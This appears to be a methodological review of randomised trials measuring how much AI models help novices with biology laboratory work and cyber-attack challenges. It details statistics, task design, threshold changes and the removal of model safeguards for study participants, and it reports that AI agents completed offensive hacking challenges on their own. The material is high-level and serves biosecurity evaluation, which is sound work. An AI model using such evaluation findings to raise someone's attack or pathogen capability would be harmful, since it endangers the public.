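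Until then, how to interpret the result depends on the threat scenario. The small gain is relevant to attackers who would already have the paper, but it probably understates the gain for those who wouldn't know what to look for. The exercise had other flaws. The researchers accidentally left a required item out of the instructions for humans, and had to drop three of the ten marking criteria for the final part.

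### Uplift and synergy

Zhang and colleagues also gave the tasks to the models alone. Their study therefore has the three conditions that Vaccaro and colleagues regard as the minimum: people alone, AI alone, and people with AI. Without the AI-alone condition, researchers can't tell whether people achieved something together with the AI or just passed on its answers. Besides the uplift ratio, which divides the score of people with AI by that of people alone, the three scores give a second ratio:

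synergy ratio = people with AI / the better of people alone and AI alone

Suppose people alone get 10% of questions right, the AI alone gets 60%, and people with AI get 40%. The uplift ratio is 4, but the synergy ratio is 0.67. These people did much better with the AI than without it, but copying its answers would have raised the uplift ratio to 6.

The real results look much like this on some task sets.

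| Task set | People with AI | AI alone | Synergy ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 0.413 | 0.411 (average model) | 1.00 |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 0.253 | 0.492 | 0.51 |
| LAB-Bench (practical biology research) | 0.422 | 0.633 | 0.67 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard academic questions) | 0.278 | 0.211 (best model) | at most 1.32 |

On the pathogen questions, people without AI scored 0.104, so the uplift ratio was 4.0, but there was no synergy. Humanity's Last Exam is the only clear case of synergy, but the evidence is weak. The study used 18 of its questions, with one participant for each, so the gap between 0.211 and 0.278 amounts to about one question. Some participants also found full questions from this set online, so the researchers stopped using it early.

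Comparing participants' scores with the best model's score is slightly unfair to the participants, because researchers learn which model is best only after scoring the answers. The participants had to choose among models that sometimes disagreed, and many were unsure which one to trust. A synergy ratio below 1 still means that someone who used the same models better could get more uplift than the trial measured, so it is not reassuring about misuse.

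### A randomised trial on cyber-attack tasks

Cyber-attack exercises can be scored on more than an answer key, because the target system can show whether an attack worked. In a "capture the flag" challenge, participants break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text (the flag), which software can check instantly. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that used such challenges, which RAND ran for the UK's AI Security Institute. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted three attack chains, each a sequence of steps that forms a complete attack. Half could use AI models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and the other half had no AI.

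On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technically skilled participants. Most estimates were not statistically significant, and almost nobody completed the harder chains with or without AI. These results are only weak evidence that uplift was small. If novices made up half the sample and about a third of them succeeded, the margin of error on their 18 points would be about 21 points either way, a range from no benefit to more than double the estimate.

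Scores for separate steps were more informative than completion. AI helped novices most with the first questions in a chain, which Aguirre and colleagues interpret as a gain in basic skills and in motivation to continue. Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster, though neither result was significant. This comparison excludes people who did not finish, so if AI enabled some weaker participants to finish slowly, their times would count only in the AI arm and make AI look less useful. Half of the participants with AI encountered refusals, which may also have reduced the gain.

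Automatic scoring removes disagreement between graders, so experts influence the trial almost entirely through how they build the challenges. They choose the weaknesses in the target system, divide the attack into steps and set the difficulty. In this trial, the harder chains were too difficult for nearly everyone. Experts also decide what to leave out, and these systems had no defenders, so an attack that any security team would notice counted as much as a stealthy one.

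Hacking contests offer larger samples but no random assignment. According to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*, about 73% of 120 teams with AI agents solved at least one challenge in the NeuroGrid contest, compared with 46% of 958 human-only teams. Teams chose whether to use AI, so differences in skill may explain part of the gap.

### What a human trial measures once the AI does better alone

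RAND's cyber results were out of date within weeks of publication. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an agent that runs commands itself instead of only advising a user. With the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models, it solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers put no meaningful cyber knowledge in their prompts and intervened only to deal with stalled processes.

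Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now do the same. That is likely for these challenges, but they did not test it with novices, who may be slower to notice that a process has stalled. The runs were also not entirely independent, since one model used progress that another had left on the target system. The earlier trial is still a poor guide to current risk. Its participants used 2025 models as chatbots and had to carry out the attacks themselves, so we can infer little from their failures about what novices could do with an agent.

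When an AI can do the whole task, a human trial mainly measures how well people use it. Their scores can rise with training or a better interface, even if the model stays the same, and fall if they overrule correct answers. Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to do better. For such tasks, developers should treat the AI's score on its own as a rough guide to what a novice could reach, and use human trials to find out what stops people from reaching it.

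The AI-alone score is a better guide in cyber than in biology because capturing a flag shows that an attack has worked, so an unskilled user can let an agent keep trying. An attacker with a written answer about virology can't check it against the correct one, as the researchers could. When participants with AI said they were 100% confident, they were right only about 45% of the time.

Some researchers try to simulate users instead of recruiting them. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents with prompts containing increasing amounts of biological detail, to imitate users with increasing knowledge. More detail did not reliably improve the results. This kind of test is easy enough to repeat for every new model, but its prompts are experts' guesses about what a novice would type. A trial could check those guesses by collecting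 the prompts that novices actually type.

Answer keys are also becoming less useful as models improve. SecureBio says that frontier models have surpassed its human-expert baselines. In *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a member of its AI team says that many biology evaluations are "pretty much saturated", meaning that models score close to the maximum. When a model that scores this high disagrees with the key, the key may be wrong, and the experts who wrote it may no longer be the best judges.

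Laboratory work is different because someone has to carry out the chatbot's advice by hand. Hong and colleagues tested novices in a real laboratory, using models from the same period as Zhang and colleagues' study. Of the novices with AI, 5.2% completed all the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without.

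## The eight-week laboratory trial of 2025

Hong and colleagues ran the trial from June to August 2025 at Active Site, a non-profit in Massachusetts that measures what AI can do in synthetic biology. They describe it as the largest and longest randomised trial of AI help for novices in a physical laboratory. Four of the 77 novices with AI (5.2%) completed all the core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the main comparison is imprecise, so readers have to decide how much weight to give the other outcomes. Most of these point to a modest benefit from AI, but they depend more than the main comparison does on choices that experts made, some after the last session had ended.

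### Who took part and what each arm could use

Participants were adults from the Boston area with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the techniques the trial tested. There was no limit on what they could already know about the subject. About 81% were undergraduates, and half studied a biological science. The 127 people who took a test of non-verbal reasoning at the end averaged about 115, on a scale where the general population averages 100. A "novice" in this trial was typically a bright science student with very little laboratory experience. People with less education might gain more from AI because they have more to learn, or gain less because they are worse at spotting its mistakes.

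All participants, including those later assigned to work without AI models, received four hours of training in how to use them. Because the training came before random assignment, it could not differ between the arms. An independent statistician then assigned participants using random numbers from a public source, so that outsiders could verify the draw. Participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions (156 hours), and 37 on average. They received hourly pay and a completion bonus.

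The comparator arm could use search engines, textbooks, research papers and YouTube, and could read online forums but not post on them. The researchers blocked AI tools, including AI summaries in search results, as well as email and messaging, and they banned studying at home. Participants in this arm therefore had less help than most people have today, since a real novice could ask a friend with a biology degree. Of the 69 who answered a question about AI use, four admitted to using it, each in no more than a quarter of sessions. Excluding those four did not change any conclusion, although people may under-report breaking a rule.

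The AI arm had the same internet access and could also use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, which are separate programs that screen conversations for dangerous content. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, say only that biosecurity safeguards were removed from "some relevant models".

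The three companies released new models during the trial, and the researchers let the AI arm use them. GPT-5 became available on study day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35. The tasks took weeks, so these models had little time to affect the result, which mostly reflects older models such as OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.

### The tasks and the main result

Together, the tasks stood in for building a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and they could try as often as they liked. Three of the five tasks made up the core sequence: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. The virus was harmless and could not replicate by itself. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* notes that the virus is generally considered simpler to build than influenza.

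| Task | How the researchers judged success | With AI | Internet only | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting (warm-up) | Accuracy and consistency of measured volumes | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture | Number of cells and share alive over three generations | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | Two DNA molecules that match their targets | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
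| Virus production | Quantity of virus | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| RNA quantification | Measurement within a factor of two of the true value | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | Success at each | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

The pre-registered primary estimand was the difference between the arms in the share of people who completed all three core tasks. Hong and colleagues used a treatment policy strategy, which keeps everyone in their assigned arm whatever happens later, so anyone who left early without finishing counted as a failure. The P-value was 0.759 on a one-sided test, so there was no sign of a benefit on this outcome.

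The difference in success rates, which the researchers had registered as their measure, was −1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −9.9 to 6.9. This is good evidence against a gain much above 7 points for people like these, with these models and in this amount of time. The risk ratio alone makes the trial look almost uninformative, because its interval runs from a quarter to more than two and a half times the comparator's success rate. The researchers had planned for a gain of about 22 points, and the median forecaster in Parry and colleagues' survey expected 15. The data are still compatible with a gain of 5 points, and whether 50 more successes per thousand novices would be tolerable is a policy question.

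Cell culture came closest to a significant result, with P = 0.059. When Hong and colleagues counted only the 128 people who met the attendance rule, 79.7% of those with AI succeeded, compared with 62.5% of those without (P = 0.025). Leaving out dropouts could bias the comparison if AI affected attendance, but the risk looks small because almost equal numbers were excluded from each arm, 13 with AI and 12 without.

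The AI arm also spent fewer days without success in cell culture, an average of 33.3 against 39.3 (P = 0.02), with anyone who never succeeded counted as spending all 53 days of the study without success. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, reports this as AI users succeeding six days faster, but part of the difference reflects the larger number of people who succeeded. This result and the attendance-based one are further analyses of the same 95 successes, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation. In their discussion, Hong and colleagues state without qualification that AI improved performance in cell culture. "Probably improved" would be fairer, since the result for everyone they randomised narrowly missed the standard they had set.

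### How partial pooling uses all five tasks

Each task had too few successes to give a precise answer alone, so Hong and colleagues combined them in a Bayesian model. Such a model starts from a range of plausible values and uses the data to update it. The result is a probability distribution for the effect, and a 95% credible interval contains 95% of that probability. A model of the kind they used has the form

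log-odds of success for person *i* at task *j* = a<sub>j</sub> + u<sub>i</sub> + (b + d<sub>j</sub>) × AI<sub>i</sub>

Here a<sub>j</sub> is how easy task j is, and u<sub>i</sub> is person i's general skill. AI<sub>i</sub> is 1 if person i was in the AI arm and 0 otherwise. The average effect of AI is b, and d<sub>j</sub> is how much the effect on task j differs from that average. The model needs u<sub>i</sub> because the 153 people attempted several tasks, so results from the same person are not independent.

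The term d<sub>j</sub> allows *partial pooling*. A model with no pooling would estimate each task's effect separately, and one with complete pooling would assume that AI helps equally with every task. Partial pooling is a compromise, roughly

pooled estimate = w × (the task's own estimate) + (1 − w) × (the average across tasks)

w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

where s is the standard error of the task's own estimate and τ is how much the true effects vary between tasks. A noisy estimate gets a small w, so the model moves it a long way towards the average.

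The published risk ratios show how strong this can be. On a logarithmic scale, the standard error is about 0.13 for cell culture and 0.35 for cloning. Suppose that τ is 0.2 and the average risk ratio is 1.2. Cell culture then keeps 70% of its own estimate but cloning keeps only 24%, and the ratio for cloning moves from 0.85 to about 1.10. An apparent disadvantage has become a small advantage because AI users did better at other things. (The actual model works with odds and estimates τ from the data, but the mechanism is the same.)

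The model estimates a risk ratio of 1.32 for completing the three core tasks (95% credible interval 0.69 to 2.35), even though the observed ratio was 0.79. For a "typical" task of this kind that the trial didn't include, it estimates a ratio of 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62) and an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all.

Pooling in effect treats the AI arm's weak results at cloning as mostly bad luck. That is sensible if AI helps with laboratory tasks in broadly similar ways, but less so if something specific went wrong with cloning. The AI models often gave participants incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, which suggests that something did. Hong and colleagues compared statistical models by how well each predicted results left out of the fitting. The version that pooled across tasks scored −309.0 and one that didn't scored −310.8, too close to settle whether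 to pool. The estimate for a "typical" task also treats the five tasks as a fair sample of some larger set, although experts picked them deliberately and one was a warm-up.

Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after the trial because low completion rates had left the planned tests with little power. Researchers who have seen a disappointing result can usually find a defensible method that gives a more interesting one, even without intending to. Hong and colleagues reduced this risk by publishing their code and the results of all four models they tried, which gave similar pooled estimates. The pooled figure is probably a better guide than the primary outcome to how much AI helped on average, but it still needs to be tested in another trial. Its interval includes 1, so it would be compatible with no effect even if the analysis had been registered in advance.

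### What progress through the steps can show

A yes-or-no outcome treats a participant who never started the same as one who failed at the last step. Hong and colleagues therefore also divided four of the tasks, all except pipetting, into 22 steps and recorded how far each person got. More people in the AI arm than in the other arm reached each step except the last one in cloning, or 21 of the 22. Active Site's summary gives 16 of 17, presumably because it counts steps differently.

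The figure of 21 out of 22 is weaker evidence than it appears, because the steps are not independent. Anyone who reached step 5 of a task had also passed steps 1 to 4, so a modest lead at the start of a task can carry through every later step. The same people also worked on all four tasks. A fair coin would give such a one-sided result only about five times in a million, but that calculation assumes independent tosses.

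An ordinal regression handles the steps within a task more carefully. It models the odds of reaching at least step *k*:

log-odds of reaching step *k* or beyond = c<sub>k</sub> + β × AI

Each step has its own difficulty, c<sub>k</sub>, but β is the same at every step, so e<sup>β</sup> is a single odds ratio for getting further. The model gains information by using every difference in progress, including differences among people who failed the task. Hong and colleagues fitted the model separately to each task and found probabilities between 81% and 96% that AI helped people get further.

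The drawback is that the model assumes AI changes the odds equally at every step, which doesn't fit cloning well. At the milestone, an intermediate target set in advance for each task, 22 people with AI had produced at least one acceptable DNA molecule, compared with 18 without. Only 12 with AI and 14 without went on to produce both molecules correctly. The odds ratio was about 1.29 at the milestone and 0.82 at the end, and a single β averages over these opposite effects. The model can therefore give a positive result even when AI produces no extra completions.

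The choice of steps also affects the result. In each task, participants completed one step just by reporting that they had started, and in three tasks they completed another by requesting materials, even the wrong ones. Completing these steps could reflect confidence more than competence. AI users submitted their first cloning requests sooner than the comparator arm but requested the correct materials at similar rates.

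In virus production, the registered milestone required a sign of success in more than 25% of the cells, and 13% of each arm met it. The step scale used a 5% threshold, on which the AI arm was ahead. Hong and colleagues call the analysis of steps exploratory, and the different results at these two thresholds show why that label matters. They argue that people who get further would be more likely to finish if they had more time. That is plausible, but a longer trial would be needed to show whether the extra time helps or people get stuck at the same final step.

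### What participants did with the AI

People in the AI arm sent an average of 23 prompts a day and spent more time with the models than on any single website. Individual use over the eight weeks ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens, the word fragments developers use to measure text. About 40% never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model diagnose the problem.

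Heavier users did not clearly do better. For cell culture, the odds ratio for success was 1.39 for heavier AI use (95% interval 0.71 to 2.73) and 0.95 for uploading more images. This is weak evidence either way, because participants chose how much to use AI, and those who were struggling may have asked more questions, which would hide a benefit. Non-verbal reasoning was a clearer predictor, with an odds ratio of 1.91 per standard deviation. Assignment to the AI arm had an odds ratio of about 1.79 for the same task, roughly the same association with success as scoring one standard deviation higher on non-verbal reasoning.

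Participants in both arms named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, said in the Hindustan Times article *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that models often gave plausible answers that were wrong.

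The strongest evidence that AI helped was in cell culture, which depends on careful handling and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy. AI users did slightly worse at cloning, where much of the difficulty lay in working out which pieces of DNA to use. This pattern fits poorly with the idea that AI supplies knowledge but cannot teach manual skill. *From Protocol to Pipette* makes a version of that argument when it contrasts the trial with the large gains Zhang and colleagues found on computer-based tasks. Small numbers could account for the difference between cell culture and cloning, but the models' faulty sequences suggest that some of the shortfall was in knowledge.

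The result also depends on both what the models could do and how well participants used them. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models and employs the trial's other senior author, warns that such trials may understate what models can do in practice if participants are slow to learn to use them, or if others later build better tools around the same models. Hong and colleagues likewise advise against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

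### How the experts' design decisions affected the result

Requiring success at all three core tasks had the clearest effect. Active Site justifies the rule because someone who failed any one of them would fail to build a virus. But the rule made the main result depend on cloning. Fourteen people with AI and nine without it succeeded at virus production, but only four of the fourteen and five of the nine also completed the rest of the core sequence. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production, so if the experts had required only those two tasks, the result would have been 14 against 9, a risk ratio of 1.54 instead of 0.79. A defensible change in the definition of success could therefore have reversed the direction of the main result, though neither ratio is statistically significant.

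The rule also focused the main comparison on a few very able people. If success at each task had been independent of success at the others, about 1.2% of the comparator arm would have completed all three. The actual figure was 6.6%, so the same people tended to succeed repeatedly. Part of the difference arises because cell culture had to come before virus production, but allowing for that raises the expected figure to only 2.2%. The primary outcome therefore mostly measures whether AI enlarges the small group of people who can complete all three tasks. That is relevant to misuse, where a few capable people matter most, but a trial would need far more participants to measure it well.

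Splitting the workflow into separate tasks gave the researchers much more data. Participants received the DNA they needed for virus production, so those who had failed at cloning could still attempt virus production, whereas in a real project one failure would have stopped the work. The separation was also a safety measure, because the tasks used unrelated, low-risk materials that could not combine into anything dangerous. However, nobody had to make the output of one stage work in the next, so the trial probably overstates how many novices could carry out a whole project. It also did not test whether AI would help them join the stages together.

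The tasks were not fully separate, which complicates comparisons between them. AI users succeeded more often at cell culture, so more of them qualified to attempt virus production. Among participants who had passed cell culture, 26% of those with AI and 21% of those without succeeded at virus production, a ratio of 1.23, compared with 1.54 for the full arms. Much of the apparent gain in virus production may therefore have come from cell culture. The comparison among those who passed isn't randomised, though, because AI may have brought weaker participants through the first stage. Participants also chose which available task to work on, so success at one partly reflects the time they took from others.

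The experts gave every participant a fully equipped laboratory, which removed two obstacles that a real group would face: obtaining materials and setting up a workspace. This must have raised success in both arms, but it could have led the trial to either understate or overstate AI's uplift in practice. If AI is particularly useful for finding suppliers and planning purchases, the trial missed some of its benefit. But those obstacles might stop nearly everyone, with or without AI, and then even a large gain at the bench would change little. Trials of written plans cover acquisition, but they used different participants and models, so their results can't simply be added to this trial's.

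*From Protocol to Pipette* describes another route that the trial did not test, in which a novice designs an experiment with AI and has trained staff or an automated laboratory carry it out. According to the commentary, the practical barriers would then largely disappear. They might, but an experiment designed around a wrong sequence would still fail unless the staff noticed the mistake.

Participants had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items, so identifying the right ones was part of the test. Zhang and colleagues had instead given both groups the key paper in their long virology exercise, and AI brought no measurable gain. A list of only correct materials might similarly have removed one of the things AI could help with. AI made participants faster at this stage but no more accurate, so including the irrelevant items probably exposed a weakness of the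 2025 models. Choosing from the inventory was still easier than finding materials in reality, because the right items were guaranteed to be there.

### Four changes to the rules

Hong and colleagues changed their plans several times after registering the trial. Their paper gives the timing and the reasons.

| Change | When | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An easier pipetting milestone, with errors up to 10% instead of 5%, let people move on to other tasks | Day 2 | Few people were passing |
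| The amount of DNA required in cloning fell fivefold | Before anyone submitted a sample | The supplied kits could not yield the original amount |
| The quantity of virus required for success fell fivefold | After the trial, before unblinding | Participants had received limited amounts of DNA, and the new level matched what staff could achieve |
| Fisher's exact test replaced a test based on the normal distribution (a z-test) | Before unblinding | There were too few successes for the z-test to be reliable |

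The first change was probably harmless, because pipetting was not part of the primary outcome and the new rule applied to both arms. It may have slightly reduced the measured benefit of AI. People with AI passed the full pipetting test about a day sooner at the median, so a strict gate would have delayed the comparator arm longer. The change in the cloning threshold came before there were any samples whose results could have influenced it.

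The change of test shows that an amendment can affect a trial's findings even when nobody has a bad motive. It did not change the conclusion for the primary outcome, where the z-test gives a P-value of about 0.64 instead of 0.759. For cell culture, a z-test without a small-sample correction gives about 0.042, so the trial would have reported a significant benefit on that task under the registered method. The reason for the change applied to the primary outcome, which had nine successes, but hardly to cell culture, which had 95. Choosing the more conservative test at least protects Hong and colleagues from suspicion that they were looking for an effect. They chose not to correct for testing four tasks, but a P-value of 0.042 would not have survived that correction.

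Lowering the virus threshold is the most serious of the four, because it changed what counted as success after everyone had finished. The case for lowering it is strong, because if trained staff could not reach the original level with the materials supplied, a participant's failure to reach it would not have been evidence of low skill. Staff could have found the problem before the trial by attempting the task with the same supplies as participants.

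As a result of the change, 14 people in the AI arm met the new standard for success but only ten met the intermediate milestone, which was supposed to be easier. The paper gives results only for the new standard. Publishing results under both the old and new standards would have let readers see whether the change altered the comparison between the arms.

### What blinding and registration protected

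Blinding gave the best protection against a biased amendment. No one who assessed samples or analysed data knew which participants had AI. The two coordinators who collected the samples did know, but they had no part in designing the trial, judging outcomes or analysing data. Participants submitted their work under coded identifiers, and staff mixed samples from both arms before testing them.

Changing a threshold while blinded does not raise the rate of false alarms. If AI makes no difference, the labels "AI" and "internet only" are effectively random, so any threshold that researchers choose from the combined results alone will favour one arm only by chance. This protection would weaken if staff guessed who was in which arm, which is possible because the arms worked in separate rooms. But instruments took most of the measurements, so a guess would be more likely to affect a decision about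 a threshold than a reading.

Blinding did not stop the researchers from seeing that overall success was low and lowering the threshold in response. This changed the meaning of the result, because the estimand went from producing one quantity of virus to producing a fifth as much. The new threshold was based on what was achievable with the trial's supplies, not on a threat assessment. A lower threshold can also change the true difference between the arms. If AI helps people reach a modest yield but not a high one, a trial will correctly show uplift at the lower threshold and none at the higher one.

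Registration makes changes to a trial visible but does not prevent them. Hong and colleagues registered the trial before participants began, but they registered the detailed statistical plan separately, after the trial had started and before unblinding. The plan could therefore take account of problems that had already appeared. This is reasonable under blinding, but it offers less assurance than a complete plan filed at the start.

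Hong and colleagues also mention independent adjudication in their introduction. Three adjudicators, who did not know which arm each participant was in, decided who had met the attendance rule and so belonged in the second analysis. Their work supports the P-value of 0.025 for cell culture, but they did not judge who had succeeded or review the thresholds or the choice of primary outcome.

### Who advised on the trial and approved publication

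An advisory board of ten people with backgrounds in biosecurity, virology and national security advised on the design. It also considered whether publishing the results could do harm, and authorised publication. Two of the funders, Sentinel Bio and the Frontier Model Forum, each had one representative on the board. Sentinel Bio funds biosecurity work, and the Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose founders include the three companies whose models the trial used. Hong and colleagues state that funders advised on aspects of the design but had no authority over it or over how the trial was run. They also thank staff at several AI developers, including those three companies, for help with design and operations.

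There are good reasons for this arrangement. Developers know how to give participants access to models without the usual safeguards, and somebody has to check a paper on this subject for dangerous detail. But the companies have an interest in the answer, because a finding of large uplift could mean costly restrictions on their products. The main result would have pleased them. Registration, blinding and public code make it unlikely that anyone biased the analysis in their favour. These measures protect less against bias in earlier choices, such as the comparator and the definition of success, on which funders could advise before there was anything to blind.

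If boards like this one can withhold alarming results for security reasons, the published record may come to look more reassuring than the full set of trials. Nothing suggests that this happened here, and the registration at least put the trial's existence on record before anyone knew the outcome. A future trial could give the security review to people with no financial ties to AI developers, and commit in advance to publishing the main success rates even if the board withholds the methods.

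## Laboratory pilots, observation and transcripts

Few public studies besides the eight-week trial have put novices in a real laboratory. According to Hong and colleagues, the others had ten participants or fewer, were short, or both. Studies that small can't measure uplift with useful precision, but they can show how people use an AI system at the bench and whether a task would suit a larger trial. Detailed records can also help explain a large trial's result, as a later analysis of the eight-week trial's notebooks and transcripts did.

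### Ten novices at Los Alamos

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a pilot that Ethan Romero-Severson and three colleagues ran at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre. They recruited ten employees who had never done laboratory work and randomly assigned five to each arm. Both arms had internet access, and one also had ChatGPT o1, an OpenAI model that newer ones have long since surpassed.

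The volunteers had to get ordinary laboratory bacteria to produce a particular protein from DNA that the researchers supplied. The work took about three days, and each day's work depended on success the day before. An instrument then checked for the protein. A technician had already confirmed that the task was possible with the same materials. Volunteers worked separately, under observation, and could try again if they failed.

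| | Internet only | Internet and ChatGPT o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Instrument confirmed the protein | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

(The written account mentions only one extra success in the comparator arm on the second attempt, but the results for individual volunteers show two, which fits the total of three.)

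If AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap in AI's favour at least as large as the one on the first attempt about 26% of the time. With five people per arm, Fisher's exact test gives a significant result only if the number who succeed differs by at least four between the arms. If the true success rates were 20% and 60%, a trial of this size would detect the difference only about one time in seven.

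Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that the task didn't separate the arms well because volunteers without AI mostly completed it. They warn that this isn't a firm finding because they helped people who got stuck, which may have narrowed the gap considerably. The first-attempt success rate without AI was 20%, which doesn't suggest that the task was easy. Four people in the comparator arm failed at their first attempt, compared with two in the AI arm, so more of the comparator arm stood to get an expert's advice before trying again. The trial was therefore partly comparing help from an AI with help from a specialist.

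### Tasks that are too easy or too hard

A trial can miss uplift if nearly everyone succeeds at the task without AI (a ceiling effect) or if nearly everyone fails even with it (a floor effect). Suppose AI halves the number of people who fail a laboratory task. The table shows what a trial would find with three versions of the task, and how many people it would need for 80% power at the usual 5% false-alarm rate.

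| Task | Success without AI | Success with AI | People needed per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy work | 90% | 95% | about 430 |
| Moderately hard work | 50% | 75% | about 55 |
| The same moderately hard work, then a final step that 4% of people pass with or without AI | 2% | 3% | about 3,800 |

With 55 people per arm, the easy task would produce about 50 successes without AI and 52 with it. The task with the very hard final step would produce one or two in each arm. Researchers who recorded only completion would probably report no significant difference for either task, although AI had halved the failures each time.

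The eight-week trial came close to a floor effect, with only about 6% of participants completing all the core tasks. Active Site says it deliberately made conditions very challenging for novices. Aguirre and colleagues had the same problem with the harder attack chains in their cyber trial. One remedy is to split the work so that people who fail at one stage can still attempt the next. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend this, and Hong and colleagues did it for most of their tasks.

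A ceiling or floor effect can be a real result rather than a design fault. If the dangerous step is as easy as its proxy, AI adds little at that step, and the worrying finding is that people can manage without it. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a small 2024 study with this kind of result. Eight people did basic laboratory tasks, some with access to a version of Claude and the others with only the internet. Anthropic saw no evidence of uplift, but both groups did surprisingly well.

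Anthropic doesn't give the success rates or the size of each group. If each group had four people, the result could have been significant only if everyone in one group had succeeded and everyone in the other had failed. So Anthropic drew no firm conclusion about uplift, but it took the result as a sign that *tacit knowledge*, know-how that is learned through practice and hard to write down, may hold novices back less than many have suggested. This is reasonable for basic tasks, but the pilot provides little evidence about harder ones. Anthropic cited the pilot as a reason to run a larger study and co-sponsored one through the Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio, both of which funded the eight-week trial.

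Romero-Severson and colleagues' ideal task is one that almost nobody in the comparator arm can complete. A trial using such a task could detect a dramatic effect, such as a rise from 2% to 40%, with about 15 people per arm. But it could easily miss a modest benefit, and it would almost certainly miss AI making people worse at the task, because a success rate of 2% has almost no room to fall. A task that about half the comparator arm can complete is better when nobody knows whether AI helps.

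They also suggest making an existing task harder by limiting the time, leaving out supplies or mislabelling samples, so that people without AI meet a problem they can't easily diagnose. But if designers choose obstacles because they expect AI to overcome them, the trial will show uplift on those obstacles, which may be quite unlike the ones an attacker would face. The obstacles should come from the threat scenario, even if this makes the task less convenient for a trial.

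### What a pilot can tell designers about difficulty

A pilot is good at finding faults that affect nearly everyone, such as unclear instructions or supplies that can't produce the required result. Two or three volunteers may be enough to find them. Hong and colleagues had to relax the pipetting standard on the second day because few people were passing, and a short pilot with novices could have revealed the problem.

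Success rates are much harder to estimate. Three successes among five people are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%, so the Los Alamos task could be hard or very easy for people without AI. To estimate the rate to within 10 percentage points, the researchers would need nearly 100 people in the comparator arm, more than the 76 in the eight-week trial. Testing with a trained technician shows only that the task is possible.

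Planning a trial around the effect seen in a pilot is especially risky. A designer who took the 40-point gap on the first attempt at face value would calculate that about 20 people per arm are enough for 80% power. If AI actually raised success from 20% to 35%, a trial of that size would detect the gain only about 19% of the time. Designers should base the sample size on the smallest uplift that would matter for the decision, and use the pilot to check that people can carry out the task as intended.

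With a small budget, it would be better to run the pilot mainly with people who have only the internet. Their results would show whether the task leaves room for improvement, and designers could adjust the difficulty before seeing any results with AI. Even so, Romero-Severson and colleagues think it would take an "immense investment" in testing candidate tasks on volunteers to find one that can reveal a difference between the trial's arms and also resembles the real threat.

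### Description and hypothesis testing

Their experience with volunteers led Romero-Severson and colleagues to the more radical view that formal hypothesis testing makes no sense for uplift studies. They argue that uplift has no clear meaning until someone specifies the attacker. For a lone person with poor equipment, it might mean finishing the task at all, while for a more demanding purpose it might mean producing a minimum quantity. They also think people vary too much in aptitude, temperament and motivation for a test to be reliable. Since nobody currently uses these studies to make a single "go/no-go" decision, they would rather have a detailed account of how AI changes what people do than a verdict on whether uplift occurred.

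Their own observations show what such an account can offer. In an early version of the study, volunteers used a form of ChatGPT with voice and video. They found it distracting and fell back on text. The model also repeatedly told people to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. Changing to o1 seemed to solve this, but its answers were so long that reading them slowed people down. These failures suggested a possible safeguard to the researchers, which was for models to refuse detailed instructions on operating common laboratory equipment. Success rates alone would not have suggested that idea. (Whether it is a good idea is another matter, because manuals are available elsewhere and legitimate users need the same help.)

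The first argument for clinical-trial standards is that an observer cannot tell whether someone who followed a chatbot's advice would have finished without it. At Los Alamos, three of the five people without AI finished. Random assignment provides the missing comparison, and pre-registration stops researchers from treating the most striking observation as the main result. Observers also usually know who has AI, which can influence what they notice and record.

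Neither side's argument is conclusive. Romero-Severson and colleagues are right that measuring uplift requires an explicit threat scenario, but a descriptive study requires one too, because observers have to decide which mistakes are serious. Defining the estimand carefully would deal with this problem and still allow a test.

Their argument from human variety works better as a case for larger samples, because differences between people can badly distort the results of small descriptive studies. Suppose that two of the ten Los Alamos volunteers were unusually good with their hands. Random assignment would put both in the same arm 44% of the time, and an observer could easily mistake their skill for an effect of the AI. A larger trial makes such an imbalance less likely and lets researchers estimate the remaining uncertainty.

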